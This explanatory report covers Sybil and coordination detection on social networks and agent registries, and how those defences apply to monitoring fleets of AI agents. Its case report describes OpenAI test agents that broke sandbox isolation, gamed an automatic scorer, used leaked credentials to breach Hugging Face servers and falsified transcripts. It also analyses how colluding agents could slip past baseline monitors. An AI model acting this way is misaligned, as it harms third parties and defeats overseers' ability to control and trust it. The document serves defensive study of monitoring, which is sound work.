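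SybilRank ranks accounts by how much trust reaches them from "seeds", accounts that staff have checked. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. Like SybilGuard, SybilRank relies on genuine accounts having few links to fake ones, so that trust reaches the fakes slowly. It stops after roughly log n steps for n accounts, before the trust has spread evenly. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that accounts don't rank higher just for having more friends.

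Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a group of five genuine accounts and a group of four fakes, with a single friendship linking the two groups. Two of the genuine accounts are seeds and start with 324 units of trust each. The table shows how the trust is distributed after four steps.

| Account | Friends | Trust | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | 131 | 43.7 |
| Seed | 2 | 93 | 46.5 |
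| Genuine | 3 | 144 | 48.0 |
| Genuine | 2 | 92 | 46.0 |
| Genuine, with a fake friend | 3 | 90 | 30.0 |
| Fake, with a genuine friend | 3 | 54 | 18.0 |
| Fake | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Fake | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Fake | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |

Every genuine account has more trust per friend than any fake. If the process continued indefinitely, all nine accounts would end up with 27 units of trust per friend, so the ranking would be useless.

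The researchers ran SybilRank on Tuenti's complete friendship graph from August 2011, which had 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. They chose the trusted seeds by inspecting about 100 accounts spread across the network's large communities, and this very small set was enough to rank the whole population.

Inspectors judged whether low-ranked accounts were fake by comparing profile photos with the stated age or address, reading posts and looking at each account's friends. The 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts were all fake. The inspectors then checked 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000. All 100 from the lowest block were fake, as were about 90% of those checked across the lowest 200,000 accounts. Above that, the share fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because fakes with many genuine friends ranked higher.

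The researchers estimated that Tuenti could find 180,000 fakes in 570 hours of inspection using SybilRank's list, compared with 10,300 hours using reports from users. They also measured how many fakes SybilRank missed, but Tuenti kept that number confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether SybilRank found most of the fakes or only the easy ones.

### Fakes with many genuine friends

Results from Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users, were much less encouraging for graph defences. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examined 667,723 fake accounts that Renren had banned. About 80% of them were not friends with any other fake account, so they did not form the separate region that SybilGuard and SybilLimit look for.

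The others formed 7,094 separate groups, each with more links to genuine accounts than between fakes. The largest group had 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to genuine accounts, or about 155 per fake. SybilRank doesn't require fakes to befriend one another, but it does require them to have few links to genuine accounts. Its guaranteed limit on the number of highly ranked fakes rises with the number of those links, so the guarantee would offer little protection here.

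The links between fakes seem to have been accidental. In a sample of 1,000 fakes from the largest group, friendships with other fakes appeared at random points in each account's life, whereas attackers who wanted to connect their accounts would probably have done so before approaching strangers. Yang and colleagues found a likely explanation: the attackers' software selected popular users to befriend. Successful fakes become popular, so the software sometimes selected them too, and fakes accept almost every request.

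Cao and colleagues suggest that Tuenti differed because people could join only by invitation, which linked every fake to at least the account that invited it. They also found dense connections among Tuenti's fakes. How accounts enter a system can therefore affect which defence works there.

The way Renren caught its fakes may also exaggerate the contrast. A detector caught about 100,000 of them by looking for accounts whose friends didn't know one another, so it was less likely to catch fakes in a tight cluster. Older methods had already caught the other 560,000 or so. A cluster that approached few strangers could have escaped both and be missing from the study.

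Yang and colleagues tested this detector on 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine accounts that volunteers had checked by hand. The detector also used the number of friend requests an account sent and the share that others accepted, which averaged 79% for genuine users and 26% for fakes. Simple thresholds caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the genuine accounts. At that false-positive rate, the detector would raise about 600,000 false alarms among 120 million users, six times the number of fakes it caught in its first six months. The deployed version adjusted its thresholds continually, so its error rate may have been lower.

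Tuenti later had the same problem with well-connected fakes. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of running SybilRank on the site's active users from February 2014. Among the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts, only 43% of those inspected were fake. Many of the fakes higher up the list had more than 300 friends, while the average user had 254.

Their own system, Íntegro, reached 95% on the same data. It first predicts which genuine users are likely to accept a fake's friend request, using details such as their number of friends and the time since their last update. It then gives those users' friendships less weight, so that less trust flows through them to the fakes. The predictions were only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 76%, but attackers don't control genuine users' habits, so they can't easily manipulate them.

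Both percentages come from samples of 100 accounts, but the gap is too large to be chance. The reason SybilRank did so much worse than in 2011 is less clear. Attackers may have adapted, or earlier clean-ups may have removed the poorly connected fakes. The 2014 test also covered only active users. In simulations, both systems did badly when fakes befriended the seeds, so a trusted reference of this kind also has to be protected from attackers.

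### Groups that like the same pages

Facebook tried detecting coordination between accounts, which doesn't depend on who an account's friends are. A business that sells fake "likes" for Facebook pages needs many accounts, and because they are hard to obtain, it reuses them for many customers. This creates a pattern in which the same group of accounts likes many of the same pages.

Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) developed CopyCatch for Facebook. It searches for groups of at least n accounts that all liked the same m pages, with the likes for each page falling within a short period. A looser version requires each account to match only a set share of the pages. The researchers ran CopyCatch on as many as 10.4 billion likes.

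Facebook keeps the real settings secret, but the paper gives an example with 20 accounts, five pages and one week. Under those settings, a seller with 1,000 accounts who fills orders one page at a time, with as many likes as possible, can use all 1,000 accounts on the first four pages but no more than 19 on each later page. For 100 pages, this allows 5,824 likes in a week instead of 100,000. A cleverer seller could get more likes, and in 2013 the exact maximum was an open problem in graph theory.

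CopyCatch limits a group of accounts as a whole, which limits on individual accounts cannot do. But Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth on whether any single like was legitimate. They defined suspicious behaviour by the pattern itself, so a match shows that accounts acted together but not why.

### How SynchroTrap works

CopyCatch assumes that an account can perform each action only once, as with liking a page. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that accounts can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Their system, SynchroTrap, works as follows:

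1. It analyses each type of activity separately, because a group may coordinate its photo uploads but not its likes.
2. It records each action as an account, a time and an object. The object is either the target, such as a page, or the internet address the action came from.
3. It counts two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same object and happen close together, for example within an hour.
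4. It calculates how similar each pair of accounts was over a longer period, such as a week.
5. It links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Accounts that are connected through a chain of links form a group.
6. It discards small groups. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts, because almost all the accounts in larger groups turned out to be malicious.

The similarity in step 4 is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If A and B are the two accounts' sets of actions, this is

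$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B| - |A \cap B|}$$

For example, if one account performed ten actions, another performed eight, and six matched between the two, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5.

Grouping accounts by chains of similarity can put two accounts together even if they never acted alike, because each resembles a third. To limit the damage from mistakes, Facebook cancelled an account's action only if it matched at least one action by every other account in its group.

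In August 2013, SynchroTrap detected 1,156 groups totaling more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff checked the results by inspecting random samples.

| Activity | Groups | Accounts | Inspected accounts confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following users on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
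| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook had not previously detected about 1.9 million of these accounts, partly because it had no dedicated detectors for app installations or photo uploads. Any count of malicious accounts made before SynchroTrap would have omitted them, and there is no comparable estimate of how many SynchroTrap itself missed.

The minimum group size contributes to the high accuracy, but it would make the same settings useless for many fleets of AI agents, since a fleet of 100 could never produce a group of 200. With a lower minimum, honest agents that happen to do the same work at the same time would form groups more often.

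Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Among the reviewed accounts that installed malicious apps, attackers had created only 29%. They had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by deceiving the owners. Hijacked accounts keep their real friends, which helps explain why SybilRank ranked some of the accounts SynchroTrap found in the middle or near the top of its list.

### Spreading actions out and adding camouflage

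SynchroTrap becomes less effective when a group spreads its actions over more time or more objects. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one object without detection, but for one-hour windows over a week, that limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, too high to matter in practice. They argue more convincingly that spreading actions out costs attackers money, because attackers have to meet customers' deadlines and they pay for rented machines by use.

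The number of accounts caught liking pages and following users fell after SynchroTrap's first month. The researchers suspect that attackers had run out of accounts or had paused. The number would also have fallen if attackers had learned to evade detection.

Some services that sell likes deliver them slowly, and their accounts also like popular pages in order to resemble ordinary users. Later research found that Facebook's graph-based tools worked poorly against these services.

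Harmless actions that hide suspicious ones are known as camouflage. Hooi, Song and colleagues designed FRAUDAR (2016) to resist it. FRAUDAR searches for a set S of accounts and targets with unusually many links between them, and gives each set the score

$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\frac{1}{\log(d_j + 5)}$$

The sum covers every link from an account i to a target j within the set, and d_j is the total number of links that target j has received. A link to a celebrity with a million followers therefore counts for much less than a link to an obscure account.

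Suppose 100 accounts follow the same 20 targets, which have no other followers. With natural logarithms, this set of accounts and targets scores about 3.6. If each of the 100 accounts also follows 500 celebrities, the score stays the same, because the new links lie outside the set and don't change how many followers the 20 targets have. The attacker also can't lower the score by taking over real accounts with long histories, because their older links lie outside the set too.

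Checking every possible set would take too long, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the account or target that contributes least to the score. It then returns the highest-scoring set it encountered. Hooi and colleagues proved that this set's score is at least half the highest possible. In the example, FRAUDAR will therefore return a set that scores at least 1.8, though not necessarily the example's set.

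FRAUDAR's guarantee is about density, and legitimate accounts can also form dense groups. If 100 accounting agents all use the same 20 files, they produce the same pattern as a coordinated group of fake accounts, so showing fraud takes evidence other than density. In a test on 1.47 billion Twitter follower links, FRAUDAR found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, and tweets supplied that independent evidence by showing that most of the accounts used services that sell followers.

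FRAUDAR also doesn't use timing, so accounts can't reduce their score by acting more slowly if they still end up with the same targets. But the operator has to collect links for long enough to capture the pattern, and the group may have already caused harm by then.

### Accounts that run on language models

Language models can write different text for each account, which makes it harder to find copied messages. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer studied 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Classifiers designed to recognise machine-written text could not distinguish these accounts' posts from people's. But the accounts replied to and shared one another's posts, forming a dense cluster that revealed them.

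This supports looking at actions as well as wording, but the researchers found the accounts because some had mistakenly posted sentences in which the model identified itself as an AI. A more careful group would not have been in the sample, and it might also have avoided such obvious links between its accounts. The case therefore shows that using language models doesn't automatically hide coordination, but it can't show how often careful groups escape detection.

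### ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where anyone can register or rate an AI agent. The registries run on blockchains, which keep a permanent public record of transactions. Anduin and AgentValve base trust on payments, but ERC-8004 doesn't require reviewers to prove that they paid for or used the agent.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They also looked for reviewers that might share a principal. A new account needs money to pay transaction fees, so they identified the account that first sent money to each reviewer and traced these first payments back to their origin. They flagged reviewers whose payments had the same origin.

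| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged as Sybil | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
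| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

After the researchers removed the flagged ratings, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents (82%) across the three blockchains had none left. An operator who cleaned the data this way would have no reputation data for most of these agents. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers had supplied nearly all the ratings.

Each rating cost between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents in fees, and one top rating was enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100. The registry's built-in summary is a mean, and the software accepts extremely large positive or negative values. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed mean and limiting both the values and each reviewer's influence. A median alone would not have helped much on Base, because flagged reviewers supplied 93% of the ratings there.

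These percentages measure shared funding, which doesn't prove fraud. The researchers excluded payments from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but a currency exchange that pays customers from an ordinary account could still make unrelated people look like one group. A company may also openly run many accounts that test whether agents are working. The method can miss Sybil identities whose principal funds them from separate sources, so the true share of Sybil identities could be higher or lower than the flagged share.

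Accounts in the largest groups went through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which Xiong and colleagues consider more consistent with automated rating than with independent reviews. But automated ratings need not be self-promotion. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Lower scores could come from attacks on competitors or from a strict testing service.

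Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per account, but registration records don't reliably identify principals. On Ethereum, 1% of the accounts that owned agents held 58.5% of them, but this may overstate concentration because some of the largest registrants are platforms that register agents for other people. One account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Treating all of these as one principal's agents could leave thousands of independent owners with almost no influence, but if every address counted as a separate principal, one owner could pose as many.

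ERC-8004 resembles what *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) calls an open environment, where agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Fake identities should be much rarer in a fleet where one company issues every credential. ERC-8004's ratings also can't show how often agents act together, because they contain reviewers' scores but no logs of what the agents did.

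### Agents and owners on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the gap between agents and principals was even larger. In early 2026, the security company Wiz found records of more than 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. The average doesn't show how unevenly the agents were distributed among owners or how many were active. One person may also have opened several owner accounts.

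Having many agents doesn't make an owner malicious, and an owner's agents may all do different things. But an owner's influence on a baseline depends heavily on whether the monitor counts agents or owners. If every agent had one vote, a single owner who registered another 1.5 million agents would control about half the votes. Those registrations would add no influence under a system of one vote per identified owner, unless the owner could also pose as thousands of different people.

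## Case report: the OpenAI agents of July 2026

Counting one vote per owner doesn't help when every agent has the same owner. In July 2026, a group of agents whose only principal was OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on August 26. The first is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records for it. The second is OpenAI's own technical report.

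### How isolated agents found one another

From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a given security flaw. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and was supposed to have no contact with the others. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

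Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw they were given could not be exploited. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible in this way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. Late on July 8, one of them left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

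By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and a few ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents divided up the work of finding a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

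### How the attack became normal

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The agents hoped Hugging Face's systems held clues about how the scorer worked. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server, and another agent repeated this and posted instructions.

Participation then rose from about 20% to more than 90% among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Others arrived later and joined in quickly, bringing the total to about 700. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

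METR used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 were following an assignment and 21 wanted to help other agents (an agent could have several reasons). Most therefore seem to have joined because the attack looked useful, and relatively few because another agent had told them to. Joining offered each agent a possible advantage, unlike the arbitrary letters in the committed-minority experiments.

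Some agents were still influenced by what their peers did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

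Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

### Gaps in the records

The agents that METR studied wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board, but their transcripts are incomplete. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the activity. Agents had also falsified some entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could have missed more skilful falsification. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public details from METR's report.

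Most transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers used. These reviewers made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One reviewer's summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Another reviewer suggested that the conduct might be less worrying because the other agents on the board had approved it. A group's norm can therefore influence a monitor that reads text, even if the monitor never calculates an average.

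Both reports concern one company's models, training and tests, although METR mentions that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. The agents tried to deceive the scorer and get past automated security checks, but neither report gives any sign that they tried to poison a baseline. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Their behaviour converged because they ran on similar models, faced similar problems and had a place to share solutions.

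### The verdict depends on the peer group

Neither report tests a population baseline, so the analysis below is based on their figures. It uses an idealised feature that is 1 for agents that joined the attack and 0 for all others. A real monitor would need a substitute that separates the two groups less cleanly, such as the number of requests to Hugging Face.

With this feature, each attacker's score is √((1−ε)/ε), the formula for a colluding group whose members all have the same value. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched, so the table uses 20,000 and 50,000 as examples. For the peer group defined by task, the table assumes that OpenAI spread the agents evenly over the tasks and that 93% of the attackers had tasks that no model had solved.

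| Peer group | Attackers' share | Score of each attacker | Alarm at 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole launch of 50,000 | 1.4% | 8.4 | Yes |
| Whole launch of 20,000 | 3.5% | 5.3 | Yes |
| Agents with unsolved tasks, in a launch of 50,000 | 6% | 4.0 | Yes |
| Agents with unsolved tasks, in a launch of 20,000 | 15% | 2.4 | No |
| Agents on the board at the peak | 90% | 0.3 | No |

The attackers were a small minority of the whole launch and should have stood out against it. If they were compared only with agents that had equally hopeless tasks, they might have escaped a monitor that uses the mean, though one that uses the median would still have exposed them. Both methods fail if the baseline is only the agents on the board, where nine in ten took part. The one in ten that refused would be about three standard deviations from the mean, so a monitor that uses the mean would flag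 them instead.

Software that groups agents by behaviour could have produced a peer group much the same as the board's users, because agents on the board used the package store in the same unusual way. No operator would have chosen that group, since the board's users were not supposed to be in contact at all.

An operator might also have compared agents within a narrower group than "unsolved tasks", such as those with the same task, model and reasoning budget, which is the fairest comparison for most purposes. However, OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board, so attackers could have made up well over 15% of some of these groups. In a launch of 20,000 agents, only about 22 would have had any given task, and 11 attackers among them would have been enough to defeat a median.

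Even a comparison with the whole launch could have failed if the monitor had used the wrong feature. Besides the messages, the part of the package store that served as the main board contained about 18.8 million other entries. METR judged from a sample that more than 90% of these were related to cheating and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. Misuse would have appeared normal against a baseline built from these entries. However, these percentages are shares of entries, not of agents, and a small number of very active agents may have produced most of the entries.

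An adaptive baseline would also have had trouble. Agents had used the store to leave one another notes since May 12, and they had administrator access to it from June 26 to July 4. A baseline drawn from the two weeks before the July launch would have included much of this activity. To find a clean period, OpenAI would have had to go back before April 20, the date of the earliest file it knows an agent wrote there.

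A fixed rule would have avoided these problems. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact, so even one message between them was a violation, no matter how many other agents were also sending messages.

### Warnings at OpenAI and detection at Hugging Face

OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent use an earlier message board, as well as forbidden internet access | Its report mentions no response |
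| June 27 | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were scanning the internal network and using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–5 | The package store broke down under heavy use, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control | It rebuilt the store, restricted access and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual identity-related requests linked to the store | It stopped the tests that day and found a link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

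OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how much the contact between agents mattered. The July 19 alert came six days after the attack ended and concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI calls the requests "unusual" in its report but doesn't state what the tool had compared them with, or mention any monitor that compared agents with one another. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning, but used it mainly on internal coding work and much less on research tests such as ExploitGym.

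Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort the signals from its anomaly detection, and that it discovered the break-in because several signals were correlated. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face likely had an advantage because it could compare the agents with its own ordinary activity, against which their behaviour was unusual.

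### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research model and cut back network access for research work. It also extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The monitor is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate test runs, a trigger for escalation.

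According to OpenAI, the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this assessment after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and did not give a false-alarm rate. Such a monitor checks for specified forms of misconduct, such as deception or sabotage, so a colluding majority can't defeat it by numbers alone. It could still be too lenient, like the reviewer that gave weight to the board's approval.

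The company is also adding sensors for "workload anomalies". It does not explain how it will estimate normal behavior or protect that estimate from the agents. Its "common monitoring baseline" is a minimum level of monitoring for all research systems, not a population baseline. The plan relies on monitoring written reasoning and doesn't mention activation-based collusion detection, which OpenAI could run on its own models.

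### The message board on a German wiki

In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on September 4, 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described a second group of agents. They had found about 18,000 posts by self-identified OpenAI agents on a public German wiki. Most of the posts were on DseWiki, the site whose edits Murtuza tested for coordination. Von Arx and Byrd told Reuters they found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent behaviour.

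The agents apparently had to look up facts on the web in several timed rounds. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they used the wiki to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. Von Arx and colleagues believe a different group attacked Hugging Face, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two matters were unrelated.

The wiki also shows how quickly a group can take over a baseline. It had received only 20 edits in the previous decade, so the agents' first posts on May 24 stood out. Willison reports that a human moderator noticed them and cleaned up on June 2. In the week starting June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits. A monitor trained on that week's edits would have flagged an ordinary human edit as anomalous.

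OpenAI may have found out about the wiki long before the public did. Von Arx and colleagues dated visits from OpenAI-related internet addresses to June 21, and the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, apart from a few edits in early July. However, the researchers had only the wiki's text, not the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's internal records.

It is also unclear how many agents took part. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 names, but the agents chose these themselves, and one agent could use several. METR could match most messages on the July board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that for the wiki.

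## Which results carry over to fleets of AI agents

OpenAI itself had launched all the agents in the July 2026 attack, so fake identities played no part. On the ERC-8004 registries, anyone can register an agent, and most reviewers appeared to share a funding source with other reviewers. A defence that works in one of these populations may do nothing in the other, because the theorems and experiments rest on assumptions that only one population meets.

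| Assumption | One operator's fleet | Open population with many owners |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues identities | The operator | No authority that covers every agent |
| Whether honest agents are independent | Rarely, since many are copies of one model with similar instructions | More often, but many owners use the same few models |
| Whether trust links are costly | Messages between agents cost nothing, but the operator can decide itself which agents to trust | Payments cost money, while messages and ratings cost almost nothing |
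| Whether a trusted reference exists | The operator can build and protect one | No reference that all owners accept |
| What the monitor can see | Tool calls, messages and often written reasoning | Public actions, payments and timing |

A single operator can count its own agents, so it avoids most of the fake-identity problem. But Reid and colleagues warn that a company may believe it governs every agent in a system when customers or suppliers have connected theirs. They also describe a middle case where several organisations accept common rules. Such a marketplace can check who its members are, but each member keeps its own logs, and nobody can combine the logs until the members build shared infrastructure.

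Splitting up monitoring causes a similar problem inside one company. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that if each group of agents has its own monitor and baseline, every monitor can report normal operations while the fleet as a whole behaves in a coordinated way.

### Near-copies and coincidence

A single operator faces a harder problem because its agents are near-copies of one another. When the operator edits a shared prompt, thousands of agents may change their wording, timing and order of tool calls within the same hour. Similarity alone is therefore weak evidence of collusion. A rule that penalises similarity, such as FoolsGold, would work poorly for such a fleet, but FLTrust's comparison with a trusted reference should carry over better.

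Similarity between agents with different owners is more informative, but it can also arise without an agreement. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In local markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no way to communicate.

Agents from different developers can also adopt the same mistake. In mid-2025, four agents running on models from more than one company were organising an event in a public experiment called AI Village. One of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and from then on the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that the agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. An agent that doubted the list would have been the outlier in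 this group.

### A fleet of 10,000 agents with 200 owners

Suppose a marketplace monitors 10,000 agents. One owner has 2,000 of them, and the other 199 owners have about 40 each. Honest agents' readings on some feature follow a bell curve, and the monitor raises an alarm at 3 standard deviations. The large owner's agents then all shift up by 4 standard deviations but still vary as much among themselves as before.

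The shift raises the fleet's mean by 0.8 and its standard deviation to 1.89. The typical colluding agent therefore scores (4 − 0.8) / 1.89, or about 1.7. The median rises by only 0.32 and the scaled MAD rises to 1.38, so the same agent scores about 2.7 when those are used instead. Both scores are below the threshold.

The monitor could instead give every owner a total weight of 1. Each of the large owner's agents then has a weight of 1/2,000, and each agent of a typical small owner has a weight of 1/40. The large owner's share of the baseline falls from 20% to 0.5%, and its typical agent scores 3.97 against the weighted median and MAD.

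The table shows how many agents each method would flag in one check. The first number in each cell is the number of colluding agents flagged, and the second is the number of honest ones. The last column uses a fixed baseline from a clean period.

| Situation | Mean, equal weight per agent | Median and MAD, equal weight per agent | Median and MAD, equal weight per owner | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
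| No collusion | 0 / 27 | 0 / 27 | 0 / 27 | 0 / 27 |
| The large owner shifts | 14 / 0 | 645 / 1 | 1,670 / 20 | 1,680 / 22 |
| The large owner shifts, and a model update moves everyone by 3 standard deviations | 14 / 0 | 645 / 1 | 1,670 / 20 | 2,000 / 4,000 |
| 120 owners shift, including the large one | 0 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 0 | 5,700 / 9 |

When every agent has equal weight, the median-based monitor misses two-thirds of the colluding agents, but an operator who sorted its 646 alarms by owner would still notice that nearly all came from one owner's agents. These alarms depend on ordinary variation among the colluding agents. If all 2,000 behaved identically, each would score about 2.7 and none would raise an alarm.

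Suppose the large owner's agents spread their shift over 40 updates, moving 0.1 standard deviations each time. The final numbers in the table stay the same, because those methods compare agents with the current fleet or with a fixed baseline. But the slow shift defeats a monitor that compares each agent with its own last ten readings. Those readings are on average only five or six updates old, so the typical colluding agent stays about half a standard deviation above their average. With equal weight per owner, the monitor would flag about 43 of the large owner's agents by the tenth update, compared with the usual five.

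When a new model shifts every agent by 3 standard deviations, the fixed baseline fails, and two-thirds of its 6,000 alarms are false. Comparisons between agents still work if the update affects all agents equally. If their responses vary with a standard deviation of 1, the fleet's spread grows to 1.41 and the typical colluding agent scores only 2.8, even when each owner has equal weight.

If a majority of owners shift, equal weight per owner no longer helps. For example, 120 shifted owners supply 60% of the baseline, which becomes so wide that the monitor raises no alarms, not even the usual 27 false ones. An operator should therefore investigate a monitor that suddenly stops raising alarms. If 180 owners shift, the monitor flags about 530 of the 800 remaining honest agents.

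The fixed baseline still detects when most agents shift. But if they shift during a model update, the alarms look much like those from a harmless update, and comparing the agents with each other doesn't reveal the shift. The operator then needs evidence that doesn't come from the agents' current behaviour.

### Fixed rules and test tasks

Fixed rules provide such evidence, because no number of agents can change what a rule forbids. The July attack, in which agents broke their intended isolation, is the strongest argument for such rules, but it also showed that they need enforcement. A ban on contact can produce very few false alarms, but a numerical limit can produce many. If an honest agent exceeds a limit once in 10,000 hours of work, a fleet of 10,000 produces one false alarm an hour on average.

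Test tasks with known answers can reveal misconduct that no rule covers. Suppose that colluding agents mishandle one test task in five, honest agents mishandle one in a hundred, and all agents of one owner behave alike. This similarity helps the defender here, because the operator can test owners instead of individual agents. At fourteen tasks each, testing every owner would take 2,800 tasks, while testing every agent would take 140,000. Investigating every owner with at least one failure would catch 96% of colluding owners but also flag about 26 honest ones. Requiring two failures would reduce the false alarms to about two owners but lower the detection rate to 80%.

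The best evidence on repeated testing comes from Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*. They built 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress and tested them at 14 successive dates between 2018 and 2024, using each member's tweets up to that date. Each time, the agents answered 100 questions on public health, 100 on general politics and 100 on candy and chocolate. The candy and chocolate questions were a control, because a change in those answers would suggest general drift rather than a change of opinion.

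The agents' answers changed on all three topics, but public health was the only topic where the size of the change was significantly related to how close the date was to the first years of the pandemic (p = 0.014, against 0.11 for politics and 0.96 for candy). An operator could use control questions to tell a broad change, such as a new model, from a change in one sensitive kind of behaviour. However, the researchers knew about the pandemic beforehand, and no agent was trying to hide anything.

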